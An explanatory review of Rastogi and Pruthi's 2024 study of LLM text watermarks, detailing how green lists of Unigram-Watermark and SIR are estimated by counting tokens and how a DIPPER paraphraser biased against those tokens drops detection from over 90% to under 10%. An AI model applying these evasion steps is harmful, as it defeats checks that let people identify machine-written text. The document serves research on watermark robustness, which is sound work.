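# Rastogi and Pruthi (2024): removing language-model text watermarks by estimating the green list

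## How do green-list watermarks work, and why were some expected to survive paraphrasing?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's operator plants in its output so that a program can later recognise the text as machine-generated. In *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, Rastogi and Pruthi (2024) attacked two watermarks designed to survive rewording. They used samples of output to estimate which words each watermark favoured, then made an existing paraphrasing model avoid those words. With the detector set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, it caught more than 90% of the watermarked texts before the attack and fewer than 10% afterwards.

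### The basic scheme

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. At many positions, several tokens would work about equally well, and a watermark makes use of this freedom of choice.

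*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme on which both of the main watermarks that Rastogi and Pruthi attack are based. Before choosing each token, the program feeds the last k tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual.

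The effect of the boost depends on how much choice the text leaves. If the green tokens together had probability p before the boost, they have e^δ·p / (1 + (e^δ − 1)p) after it. With δ = 2, an even split becomes 88% green. But "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama". If "Obama" is red and had a probability of 99% before the boost, the green alternatives rise only from 1% to about 7%, so the model still nearly always writes "Obama". The watermark therefore does little harm where the wording is forced, but for the same reason it leaves little trace in code, templates or memorised passages.

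Detection needs the key and the tokenizer but not the model. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many of the n tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γn times, and the test measures the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so a text with 140 has a z-score of about 5.7. A threshold of about z = 2.3, or 117 green tokens, wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. In a trial at this length with δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in watermarked texts. They detected 98.4% of these texts at the much stricter threshold of z = 4, where the theoretical false-alarm rate is 3 in 100,000.

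A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts it catches. Raising the detection threshold lowers both, so a TPR means little without its FPR, and many papers report "TPR at 1% FPR". Researchers usually set the threshold using real human texts instead of the formula, which assumes independent draws and a bell curve. In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found that keeping the FPR at 0.1% on short texts took a z-score close to 4, while the formula gives 3.09.

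The scheme has stayed in use. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses it to watermark rephrased texts, as part of a method for proving that a particular dataset was used to train a model.

### Context width and its trade-off

The context width k determines how well the watermark withstands editing, because each token's green list depends on the k tokens before it. If someone replaces one token, the new token has an even chance of being green at γ = 0.5. The detector also computes different lists for the next k tokens. The model chose those tokens using the old lists, so they are now green only by chance. One edit can therefore affect whether k + 1 tokens count as green. For k = 5 and γ = 0.5, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that a single change adds an average of 2.5 red tokens after the edited position, in addition to any at that position.

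That argues for a small k. Secrecy argues for a large one. Anyone who collects enough output can tabulate which tokens follow a given context more often than they should, and so work out the list for that context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are 50,000 lists to learn at k = 1 and 2.5 billion at k = 2. To map every list by brute force, an attacker would have to submit about 2.5 billion tokens to the detector at k = 1, and more than 100 trillion at k = 2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought that many lists at k = 1 could be at least partly discovered "with conceivable effort". They advised a width of 2 or 3 for the basic rule, although their own experiments used 1. (Rastogi and Pruthi give the advice as one or two.)

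They also sketched a rule in which the list depends on the candidate token and one of the previous h tokens, chosen pseudo-randomly. Changing one of those h tokens then affects a given later position with probability only 1/h, so widening the window no longer increases the expected number of positions affected. Rastogi and Pruthi mainly attacked two other designs, which used different approaches.

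### One list for everything: Unigram-Watermark

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, set k to zero. Their Unigram-Watermark draws one green list from the key and uses it at every position, so a token stays green or red wherever a paraphraser moves it. With k = 1, replacing every other token with a synonym leaves half the tokens in place but still defeats the detector, because every surviving token now follows a different token.

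In the 200-token example, an attacker must turn at least 24 of the 140 green tokens red to get below the 1% threshold if the list is fixed. At k = 1, 12 replacements could be enough if each turned two green tokens red. Zhao and colleagues proved a general bound that holds whatever the attacker knows. After η edits, each an insertion, deletion or replacement, the z-score of a text marked with the fixed list falls by at most an amount proportional to (1 + γ/2)η/√n. For a context width of k, the factor 1 + γ/2 becomes (k + 1) + γ/2. At γ = 0.5, the factor is 1.25 for the fixed list and 2.25 for k = 1, so they describe the fixed list as twice as robust. Since the z-score of watermarked text grows with √n, an attacker must edit a roughly constant fraction of the text to evade detection.

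The guarantee does not cover paraphrasing as such. A paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing most of the tokens, and the guarantee is empty after that many edits. Zhao and colleagues said explicitly that they made no theoretical claim about paraphrasing. The expectation that their watermark would survive it rested on intuition, since paraphrases keep many of the original words, and on experiments. After ChatGPT had rewritten continuations of Wikipedia passages, they detected 87% of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 57% for the k = 1 scheme. The lead was smaller on answers to Reddit questions, at 44% compared with 33%.

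Zhao and colleagues conceded that an attacker who observes enough text may learn to guess the fixed list. They called this a trade-off between robustness and learnability, and chose robustness. They argued that an attacker without access to the original model would find it surprisingly hard to build a useful attack, and supported this with their own test. They also argued that an operator could refresh the list occasionally.

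### Lists that follow meaning: SIR

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to achieve both properties at once with SIR, the scheme in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*. Its green list depends on the meaning of all the preceding text, not on the exact tokens. An embedding model, a network that gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors, converts everything written so far into a vector. A small trained network of four layers then converts the vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. A final step pushes nearly all of these numbers to +1 (green) or −1 (red), and the program multiplies them by δ and adds them to the logits. Replacing a word with a synonym barely changes the vector, so the lists for later tokens should barely change, while a change of subject should produce a new list.

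The network has to learn this behaviour, because its architecture doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues trained it to minimise two quantities.

The first, the similarity loss, takes a pair of texts and penalises the gap between the similarity of their two lists and a target computed from the similarity of their embeddings. Both similarities are cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Raw embedding similarities mostly fall between 0 and 1, so Liu and colleagues stretched them by subtracting the average, multiplying by 20, and applying the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The average in their data was about 0.45. A pair of texts at 0.55 gets a target of 0.96, meaning nearly identical lists, and a pair at 0.35 gets −0.96, meaning nearly opposite ones. The target changes sharply near the average, and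 this method depends on embeddings that spread out around the average as they did for the training texts.

The second, the normalization loss, keeps the lists balanced. It pushes the values within each list to average zero, so that green and red tokens offset each other, and pushes all values towards the same size. It also pushes each token's values to average zero across different texts. Secrecy depends on this last requirement, because if every token is green about as often as it is red, the boosts cancel out and counting words over a large and varied sample reveals nothing.

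In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found that SIR survived rewrites about as well as the fixed list and was about as hard to decipher as a scheme with k = 3. They warned that they could not guarantee near-zero scores for unwatermarked text that was out-of-domain, meaning unlike the text used to train the network. The network learned to link meaning to lists from the same examples, so that link is not guaranteed either.

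### Paraphrasing, as researchers saw it in 2023 and 2024

The standard tool for testing these claims was DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built it to attack detectors and described it in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of matching paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels, treating each pair as paraphrases. Each pair had one label for how much the wording differed and another for how much the order differed, so users can control each separately. The L20 setting is meant to change roughly a fifth of the wording, and L60 much more.

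Krishna and colleagues also checked that paraphrases kept the meaning of the original, because an attack that garbles the text would prove nothing. They used P-SP, an automatic score of similarity in meaning, and counted a paraphrase as faithful if it scored above 0.76, the average for pairs of human translations. Random paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09.

Ordinary paraphrasing did weaken watermarks. On 300-token texts from the model GPT2-XL, carrying the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, detection at 1% FPR fell from 100% to 97% after L20 and to 69% after L60. Heavy reordering on top of L60 brought it to 57%. But the alternatives fared far worse: DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing without any watermark, dropped from 70% to 5%. Krishna and colleagues concluded that, of the five existing detectors they attacked, watermarking was the most resilient.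 (They added that even a 1% FPR is probably too high for practical use.)

In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this to argue, more optimistically, that paraphrasing only raises the amount of text the detector needs. A paraphrase nearly always reuses some phrases, and every reused phrase longer than the context width keeps its green tokens. If each token remains more likely to be green than chance by a fraction ε, the detector needs z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ) tokens to reach a given z-score. At γ = 0.5 and the 1% threshold, a text that is 60% green (ε = 0.2) takes about 136 tokens to detect, and one that is 55% green takes about 540.

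In their hardest test, fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked passages to remove the watermark while keeping the length and meaning, with gift certificates for the best performers. The students did better than DIPPER or GPT-3.5, but the detector still caught their texts after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. This was strong evidence that the watermark was reliable against the threat the study set out to model, a rewriter who knows that a watermark exists but not how it works. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024) summarize the study as concluding that watermarking is extremely reliable for longer texts.

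The length argument holds only if ε stays above zero, and a rewriter who doesn't know the green list cannot deliberately lower it. In an appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues described how someone with the key could do so. By running a paraphraser such as DIPPER on their own machine, an attacker could subtract δ from the green logits and adjust the amount during generation until exactly a share γ of the tokens were green. The watermark would then be undetectable in text of any length. To prevent this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed making the context wide enough that the key would be hard to discover, or using many keys at once. Unigram-Watermark has neither protection, because it uses a single green list and a context width of zero.

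## How can the green list be inferred from a model's output?

To steer a paraphraser away from green tokens, an attacker must first find out which tokens are green without the key, which only the operator holds. Rastogi and Pruthi assume an attacker in roughly the position of an ordinary customer, who can send prompts to the watermarked model and read the replies but has no access to the model's weights, a detector or an unwatermarked copy of the model. As their reference for unwatermarked text, they used human writing, which anyone can download, whereas Jovanović and colleagues, whose attack appeared at about the same time, used a language model.

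Rastogi and Pruthi also say that the attacker lacks the model's tokenizer. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which goes through the vocabulary token by token and so needs the text split into those tokens. This conflict matters little in their main experiments, because they used LLaMA-7B, whose tokenizer is public.

### Counting tokens

Rastogi and Pruthi gave the watermarked model 50-token openings from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and had it continue each one for 256 tokens. About 780 continuations make up 200,000 tokens. For every token v in the vocabulary they then computed

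Δ(v) = (share of v in the watermarked text) − (share of v in the human text)

and called v green if Δ(v) was at least 0.000001, and red otherwise. The human shares also came from OpenWebText, so the two sides of the comparison covered similar subjects.

The threshold mainly determines how the attacker classifies tokens they have hardly seen. In a sample of a million tokens, a token that occurs once has a share of exactly 0.000001. A token that appears in neither text has a difference of zero, which is below the threshold, so it counts as red.

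Such a simple count can work because the green list is fixed, so the boost favors the same tokens at every position. When green and red tokens split the probability evenly, δ = 2 raises the green share to 88%, which makes each green token 1.76 times as likely as before and each red token 0.24 times as likely. The boost has less effect where the context forces the wording, but it never makes a green token less likely or a red one more likely.

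A word that normally makes up one token in a thousand should appear about 200 times in an unwatermarked sample of 200,000 tokens. If the factors above applied throughout a watermarked sample of that size, the word would appear about 350 times if it was green and 50 times if it was red, while chance alone would change the count by only 15 or 20. A token that normally appears once in a million would usually be absent from a sample of this size, whether it was green or red.

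Boosting a word can occasionally make it appear less often, because the word also changes the text that follows. Zhao and colleagues gave the example of a prompt that asks the model to name a colour and then write a poem without naming it again. Boosting "green" makes the model more likely to choose it as the colour, and the poem must then avoid the word. They had to exclude such cases from their proofs, but such cases should have little effect on a count over hundreds of ordinary continuations.

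The method depends on the green list staying the same. Against the original scheme with k = 1, an attacker has to keep a separate count for each preceding word, as Sadasivan and his co-authors did in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They queried a watermarked model, OPT-1.3B, a million times and estimated a green list for each of 181 common English words. They wanted to forge the watermark, and with a tool that displayed the estimated lists, people could write sentences that the detector attributed to the model.

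### Scoring the estimate

Researchers usually score a guessed green list with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of tokens in the guessed list that are green, and recall is the share of all green tokens that are in the guessed list. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

The ordinary F1 score weights every vocabulary entry equally, so a fragment of a rare surname counts as much as "the". Rastogi and Pruthi objected that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the more common half would account for about 94% of running text. They therefore proposed a generation-based F1, which scores the estimate on text generated by the watermarked model and counts a token each time it appears.

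Suppose an estimate of the green list contains the more common half of the green tokens and no red tokens. Its precision is 1. If each vocabulary entry counts equally, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. But if the tokens it contains make up 95% of all green occurrences in generated text, its recall on that text is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.97. The second score is more relevant to an attacker, since a paraphraser rarely needs the tokens missing from the estimate.

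Both versions of F1 have the weakness that an attacker can score well by calling every token green. If half the vocabulary is green, this gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the F1 is 0.67, the same as for the useful estimate above. The score is even higher on generated text, because the watermark has made most of the tokens green.

### What the counts recovered

With 200,000 tokens, Rastogi and Pruthi reached a generation-based F1 above 0.8 for both Unigram-Watermark and SIR, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The table below shows their results with a million tokens. For the last column, they repeated the estimate with a different human corpus, the news-like part of C4, a large collection of web text.

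| Scheme and scoring | Precision | Recall | Red tokens called green | F1 | F1 with C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram-Watermark, by vocabulary entry | 0.89 | 0.48 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Unigram-Watermark, generation-based | 0.96 | 0.92 | 9% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| SIR, generation-based | 0.88 | 0.80 | 24% | 0.83 | 0.79 |

For Unigram-Watermark, nearly all the gap between 0.62 and 0.93 comes from recall. The estimate misses about half of the green entries in the vocabulary, but those entries account for only 8% of the green tokens in generated text. Rastogi and Pruthi concluded that ordinary F1 makes a watermark look more secure than it is. They found the same gap with smaller green lists, at γ = 0.1 and 0.25. They also tested Mistral 7B with C4 as the human corpus, and the generation-based scores were 0.95 for Unigram-Watermark and 0.79 for SIR.

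The F1 score of 0.83 for SIR is weak evidence by itself. The figures in the table imply that about 70% of the generated tokens were green, and an attacker who called every token green would score about 0.82 on such text. The score of "over 0.8" from 200,000 tokens is weak evidence for the same reason. It is more informative to compare how often green and red tokens were labeled green. These rates were 80% and 24% for SIR, and 92% and 9% for Unigram-Watermark, whereas blind guessing would give two equal rates. The count clearly provided some information about SIR's green tokens, though a good deal less than it provided about Unigram-Watermark's fixed list.

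These results all used δ = 2, and a weaker boost would produce smaller differences in word frequency. The human baseline may also suit some models better than others. LLaMA-7B is a plain text-continuation model, so its word frequencies should be fairly close to those of web pages. A chat assistant favours certain words even without a watermark, and an attacker who compared its output with web text could mistake those words for green ones.

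### Why counting worked on SIR

As expected, counting tokens in the output recovers a green list that never changes. This method should have failed on SIR, because Liu and colleagues trained its network to favour no token on average.

To see why it did not, Rastogi and Pruthi took pairs of contexts and compared the similarity of their embeddings with the similarity of the lists the network produced for them. On text like the training data, the network gave similar lists to similar contexts and different lists to dissimilar ones, as designed. On out-of-domain text, the lists were highly similar even when the contexts were not, so SIR is close to a watermark with a fixed list, which an attacker can recover by counting. Rastogi and Pruthi suggested that other watermarks with learned lists could have the same problem.

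They did not trace the failure to a particular part of the network, but two details of SIR's construction may make it worse. The final step, which pushes the network's outputs towards +1 or −1, begins by multiplying them by 1,000. A raw output of 0.003 becomes 0.995, which is almost a full boost, so a slight bias towards a token on unfamiliar text would make it green nearly every time. The network also has only 1,000 outputs, which Liu and colleagues assigned to tokens at random. With LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, each output sets the colour of about 32 of them, so one skewed output would give all 32 a lasting bias.

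### Why the designers' own tests looked safer

Both teams of designers had tried to infer the lists themselves, and both came away reassured.

Zhao and colleagues ran almost the same count on Unigram-Watermark, with the same γ and δ as in Rastogi and Pruthi's main experiments. They queried a watermarked LLaMA-13B 2,500 times, collected 0.7 million tokens and called a token green if it was at least as frequent in this output as in human text. The result depended heavily on the human text. F1 was 0.76 with people's answers to the same prompts, 0.61 with a general sample from C4, and 0.46 with a small set of English essays by non-native speakers. They concluded that an attacker could make "non-trivial inferences" about which tokens were green but could hardly be sure of them. They based their optimism about attackers on this result and on a poor result from swapping green words for synonyms.

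Zhao and colleagues' 0.61 is practically the same as the 0.62 that Rastogi and Pruthi got when they scored by vocabulary entry, but the two teams interpreted their results in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues gave every entry equal weight, so they could not tell whether their mistakes fell on common tokens or rare ones. Some of the mistakes would not have hindered an attacker, because with a threshold of zero, their rule calls a token green if it appears in neither text, and misclassifying a token that nobody writes does no harm.

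Their comparison may also have been cruder than necessary. According to Rastogi and Pruthi, Zhao and colleagues compared absolute counts, not shares. If so, because they had 0.7 million watermarked tokens and a million from C4, a token had to be more than 1.4 times as common in the watermarked text to count as green. A watermark that raised the green share of the text from 50% to 70% would make green tokens about 1.4 times as common on average, so the comparison would have missed many of them.

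Liu and colleagues assessed SIR's security partly by counting its possible green lists. Because SIR uses all the preceding text, it could in principle have far more lists than a scheme with a short context. They recognised that many of these lists would be nearly alike and that they could not calculate how many were distinct, so they ran an experiment.

Rastogi and Pruthi took the 181 common words from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and analysed 2,000 generated texts of 200 tokens each. They guessed that a word was green if it was more frequent in these texts than in natural text, and measured how often the guesses were right. For the schemes with hashed contexts, they counted words after fixed preceding words. In this test, SIR's result was close to that of a scheme with k = 3. The comparison is reassuring because 181 words can form almost six million three-word contexts,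 and a sample of 400,000 tokens provides little information about most of them.

SIR is meant to give similar meanings similar green lists, so an attacker who asks about only one subject should see a nearly constant list, even when the network works perfectly. To test this weakness, Liu and colleagues repeated the count within broad categories, such as species, and narrower ones, such as animals. The guesses improved slightly, but SIR still resisted them far better than the scheme with k = 2.

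The choice of text may explain why Liu and colleagues found so little. They trained the network on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran the security test on a dataset from DBpedia, which is itself derived from Wikipedia. They therefore probably tested secrecy on the kind of text for which the network's lists vary most. They did not repeat the word count on unfamiliar text, and their warning about out-of-domain text concerned the detector's scores, not secrecy. Sample size cannot explain the result, because they had twice the 200,000 tokens that later sufficed for Rastogi and Pruthi, and common words are the easiest to classify.

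However, this explanation is incomplete. Rastogi and Pruthi estimated SIR's green list from continuations of OpenWebText pages. The estimate also helped them remove the watermark from continuations of Wikipedia articles, where the lists should have varied more. Perhaps a model's continuation of an article differs enough from the article itself to count as out-of-domain.

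## How far does detection fall when the paraphraser avoids green tokens?

An attacker who has estimated the green list still needs a way to rewrite text with fewer of the listed tokens. Rastogi and Pruthi used DIPPER and trained no model, unlike later attacks that train a paraphraser to evade detection. DIPPER is a language model, so an attacker can bias it against green tokens, just as the watermark biases the original model toward them. At each step, the attacker subtracts a small constant from DIPPER's logit for every token on the estimated list, then samples the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had described the same method for someone who holds the key.

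Rastogi and Pruthi say only that the constant is small. If it were 2, as in the watermark, a 50% chance of a green token would fall to 12%. A green name with a 99% probability would fall only to 93%, so the paraphraser would rarely replace it. Like the watermark's boost, the penalty mostly affects positions where another word would also fit.

The attacker must run the paraphraser on their own hardware to change its logits. They must also convert the green list from LLaMA's tokens to DIPPER's, because the two models split text differently. Rastogi and Pruthi do not explain how they did this, but many common English words are single tokens in both vocabularies.

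### Results on Wikipedia text

In the main experiment, LLaMA-7B was given the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles and generated the next 200, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. Rastogi and Pruthi used 500 continuations for each setting, and used the next 200 tokens of the real articles as human text. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR and the median P-SP, which measures similarity in meaning.

| Attack | Unigram-Watermark: TPR | Unigram-Watermark: P-SP | SIR: TPR | SIR: P-SP |
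|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 1.00 | 93.3% | 1.00 |
| DIPPER, L20 | 88.7% | 0.95 | 45.5% | 0.94 |
| DIPPER, L60 | 62.8% | 0.90 | 24.0% | 0.90 |
| DIPPER with green list, L20 | 3.2% | 0.87 | 7.3% | 0.88 |
| DIPPER with green list, L60 | 0.2% | 0.78 | 3.8% | 0.81 |

The detector catches 62.8% of the Unigram-Watermark texts after plain L60 but 3.2% after L20 with the list, although the two preserve meaning about equally well as measured by P-SP.

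Plain DIPPER reduced detection of SIR more than detection of Unigram-Watermark. *Watermark under Fire* (2024), an evaluation of many schemes, also found Unigram-Watermark's fixed green list especially robust to DIPPER. When DIPPER avoided the estimated green tokens, detection rates were slightly higher for SIR than for Unigram-Watermark. Rastogi and Pruthi attribute this to their less accurate estimate of SIR's green tokens.

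Detection of both watermarks also falls sharply at a more lenient threshold of 10% FPR. The detector caught 92.1% of Unigram-Watermark texts after plain L60 paraphrasing, but only 1.9% when DIPPER used the estimated green list. For SIR, the rate fell from 62.3% to 10.2%, which is about how often the detector flags human text at this threshold.

A TPR below the FPR means that attacked texts score lower than human texts. For Unigram-Watermark at L60, the paraphraser apparently avoided green tokens so thoroughly that its output contained fewer of them than human text does. Zhao and colleagues' detector flags only scores above a threshold, but an operator could also flag unusually low ones. Rastogi and Pruthi did not test this, and judging by their figures, it would probably help little with short texts. If human and attacked texts' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the attacked texts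 average 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations below the human ones. A test that wrongly flagged the lowest-scoring 1% of human texts would then catch only about 5% of the attacked ones. It would catch more of the longer texts, but an attacker could respond by using a smaller penalty.

### Why synonym replacement had failed

Zhao and colleagues had also tried to remove Unigram-Watermark with an estimated list. They looked up each supposedly green word in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and replaced it with a red synonym where one existed. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

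With the green list estimated from C4, the AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.93. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model and often a rough sign of poor quality, rose from 45 to 189. Even with the true list, the AUC was still 0.84, and perplexity reached 193. Zhao and colleagues concluded that evading detection was difficult even for someone who knew every green token.

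The poor estimate was therefore not the main obstacle. By vocabulary entry, the C4 list was about as accurate as the one that Rastogi and Pruthi later used with success. Words such as "the" and "of" have no useful synonyms in WordNet, some words have only green synonyms, and a replacement that ignores the sentence often does not fit. A paraphraser can recast the whole sentence and choose among the wordings that suit it. In Rastogi and Pruthi's tests, perplexity actually fell, from 14.5 for the watermarked Unigram-Watermark texts to 11.1 after the strongest attack. (They used LLaMA-13B to measure it and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3, so only the directions are comparable.)

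Synonym replacement would also have hidden more texts from the detector than one might expect from an AUC of 0.93. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC corresponds to a TPR of about 40% at 1% FPR, and an AUC of 0.84 to about 18%. However, the attack greatly reduced the quality of the texts.

### Other models, texts and detectors

Rastogi and Pruthi repeated the attack on two other language models, with smaller green lists, and with openings from arXiv papers and BookSum, a collection of literary texts. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR. Rastogi and Pruthi did not report L60 with the list for arXiv or BookSum.

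| Test | Scheme | No attack | Plain L60 | L20 with list | L60 with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Unigram-Watermark | 99.4% | 81.8% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | SIR | 100% | 69.3% | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Unigram-Watermark | 98.4% | 64.6% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SIR | 83.3% | 25.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| γ = 0.1 | Unigram-Watermark | 97.0% | 49.2% | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| γ = 0.25 | Unigram-Watermark | 99.0% | 65.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
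| arXiv papers | Unigram-Watermark | 100% | 57.2% | 2.4% | – |
| arXiv papers | SIR | 98.6% | 23.1% | 2.6% | – |
| BookSum | Unigram-Watermark | 99.8% | 92.0% | 9.8% | – |
| BookSum | SIR | 99.3% | 39.1% | 16.8% | – |

In every row, paraphrasing at L20 with the estimated green list evades detection better than paraphrasing at L60 without it. With the list, detection at L20 is still above 10% in four of the ten rows, with a maximum of 16.8%, while detection at L60 never exceeds 4.2%.

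They also attacked EWD, a detector that Lu, Liu and colleagues proposed in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024). EWD leaves the generation of watermarked text unchanged and gives each token a weight W that grows with its entropy, a measure of how open the choice was at that point. A green token counts for little where the context forced the wording. As *BiMarker* (2025) sets out, the test score becomes

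z = (sum of W over green tokens − γ · sum of W over all tokens) / √(γ(1 − γ) · sum of W² over all tokens)

The weighting helped against ordinary paraphrasing: EWD still caught 99.2% of texts at L20 and 93.2% at L60. When the paraphraser used the estimated green list to avoid green tokens, those rates fell to 9.0% and 0.2%, probably because EWD relies most on the open positions, where the penalty on green tokens has the greatest effect. Rastogi and Pruthi do not state the context width for this test, but it was probably zero, since a single estimated list should do little against a watermark whose lists keep changing.

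### The exception: Adaptive Text Watermark

One watermark, from Liu and Bu's (2024) *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models*, largely withstood the attack. Like SIR, it uses a trained network to derive green tokens from the meaning of the preceding text, but it applies them differently. A small auxiliary model estimates the entropy at each position, and the program leaves the logits unchanged where entropy is low. At the other positions, about 71% of the total in a test with OPT-6.7B, the program multiplies the logits of green tokens by 1 + δ instead of adding δ. Liu and Bu also trained the network on paraphrased, expanded and shortened versions of its training sentences so that rewording would barely change its output.

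Rastogi and Pruthi detected 96.5% of these texts before any attack. Plain DIPPER reduced this to 67.2% at L20 and 43.5% at L60. Adding the estimated list lowered the rates by only about ten more percentage points, to 57.2% and 33.7%. They attribute the limited further drop to the network, which they found generalizes better than SIR's to out-of-domain text.

Another possible cause is that this scheme skips low-entropy positions and scales logits instead of adding to them, either of which may make green tokens harder to identify by counting. Liu and Bu held the network's input constant, so that the green list never changed, and guessed that the 50 most frequent of 181 common words in the output were green. Only 57% of the guesses were right, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The same method was right 96% of the time for a watermark with an ordinary fixed list. Generalization cannot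 explain the difference, because the list was fixed in both cases. Rastogi and Pruthi did not report how accurately they estimated the green tokens for this scheme, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Liu and Bu's further argument, that an attacker would see no noticeable bias toward green tokens, is weaker than it looks. They infer this from the share of green tokens in their paraphrased texts, which they report as only 49.9%. But that figure appears to count every token at an unmarked position as not green, since 71% of positions were marked and 70.6% of the tokens there were green, which gives about 50% of all tokens. If so, the figure can't be used to judge bias.

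A watermark that resists this attack can still be vulnerable to ordinary paraphrasing. Plain L60 hid more than half of the Adaptive Text Watermark texts, compared with 37% of the Unigram-Watermark texts. Translation reduces detection even more. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, detected 64.6% of Adaptive Text Watermark texts after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them, but only 1.3% after it translated them into German and 0.3% after it translated them into French.

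### How strong is the evidence?

The main doubt about the strongest results is the quality of the paraphrases. Using the list at L60 lowered the median P-SP for Unigram-Watermark from 0.90 to 0.78, just above the 0.76 that Krishna and colleagues required of a faithful paraphrase. Half the paraphrases therefore scored 0.78 or less, and a good many probably fell below 0.76, but Rastogi and Pruthi still counted these as successful evasions. They had no human readers judge them, and low perplexity shows only that a text is predictable, not that it is accurate or complete. The evidence for evasion is much stronger at L20, where the median was 0.87 and the detector still caught only 3.2%.

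It is less certain how much of SIR's fall was due to the list. Rastogi and Pruthi detected 24.0% of SIR texts after plain DIPPER at a lexical setting of 60 (L60), whereas Liu and colleagues had detected 76.5%. Both teams used LLaMA-7B and 200-token outputs, but Liu and colleagues took 30-token openings from C4 instead of 50-token openings from Wikipedia. SIR's network had learned from Wikipedia, and its lists vary less on out-of-domain text, which could have made it more robust on C4. However, arXiv papers are also out-of-domain, and the detection rate there was only 23.1% after plain L60. The language model also matters, since the rate was 69.3% with Pythia on the same Wikipedia openings. Schäfer and colleagues found a rate of 63.1% with a newer Llama model and GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser. SIR may thus be more robust against ordinary paraphrasing than the main experiment suggests. When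 the paraphraser used the list, the rates were 3.8% for LLaMA and 4.2% for Pythia, a much smaller difference than without it.

The results for Unigram-Watermark do agree. Zhao and colleagues detected 64% to 78% of its watermarked texts in their own DIPPER tests, close to the 62.8% that Rastogi and Pruthi found at L60.

All these attacks used 200-token texts, but detection after ordinary paraphrasing depends heavily on length. For the original scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, *BiMark* (2025) reports that detection after DIPPER at a lexical setting of 20 rose from 15% of 50-token texts to 71% of 300-token texts. Longer texts should not help the standard detector against the strongest attack on Unigram-Watermark, because that attack leaves no surplus of green tokens. SIR texts kept a small surplus after L20 with the list. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the detector might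 catch half of them if they were a few thousand tokens long.

Rastogi and Pruthi leave to future work the schemes that change how tokens are sampled without altering the logits. They also do not study how well a person could remove a watermark by hand using the estimated list, and they note that paraphrasing with a large model takes considerable computing power. The original scheme, with a context width of one or more, was not a main target either. To attack it, someone would need a separate estimate of the green list for each context and a paraphraser that switched lists as it wrote.

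## Do other attacks and newer watermarks bear the finding out?

Rastogi and Pruthi estimated green lists that never change or, in SIR's case, change less than they should. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker can also infer lists that change with the preceding words. They collected 30,000 replies from a watermarked chat model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. Their main target was SelfHash, a variant that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had recommended. In SelfHash, a token's colour depends on the token itself and usually on one of the three tokens before it.

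The replies contained at most 24 million tokens, far too few to cover the 125 trillion possible three-token contexts in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But only one of the three preceding tokens matters at a time, so Jovanović and colleagues could pool evidence from all the contexts in which that token appeared. Without pooling, their success at forging the watermark fell from around 80% to below 50%. Relying on one token at a time helps SelfHash resist editing, but it also makes the watermark easier to learn.

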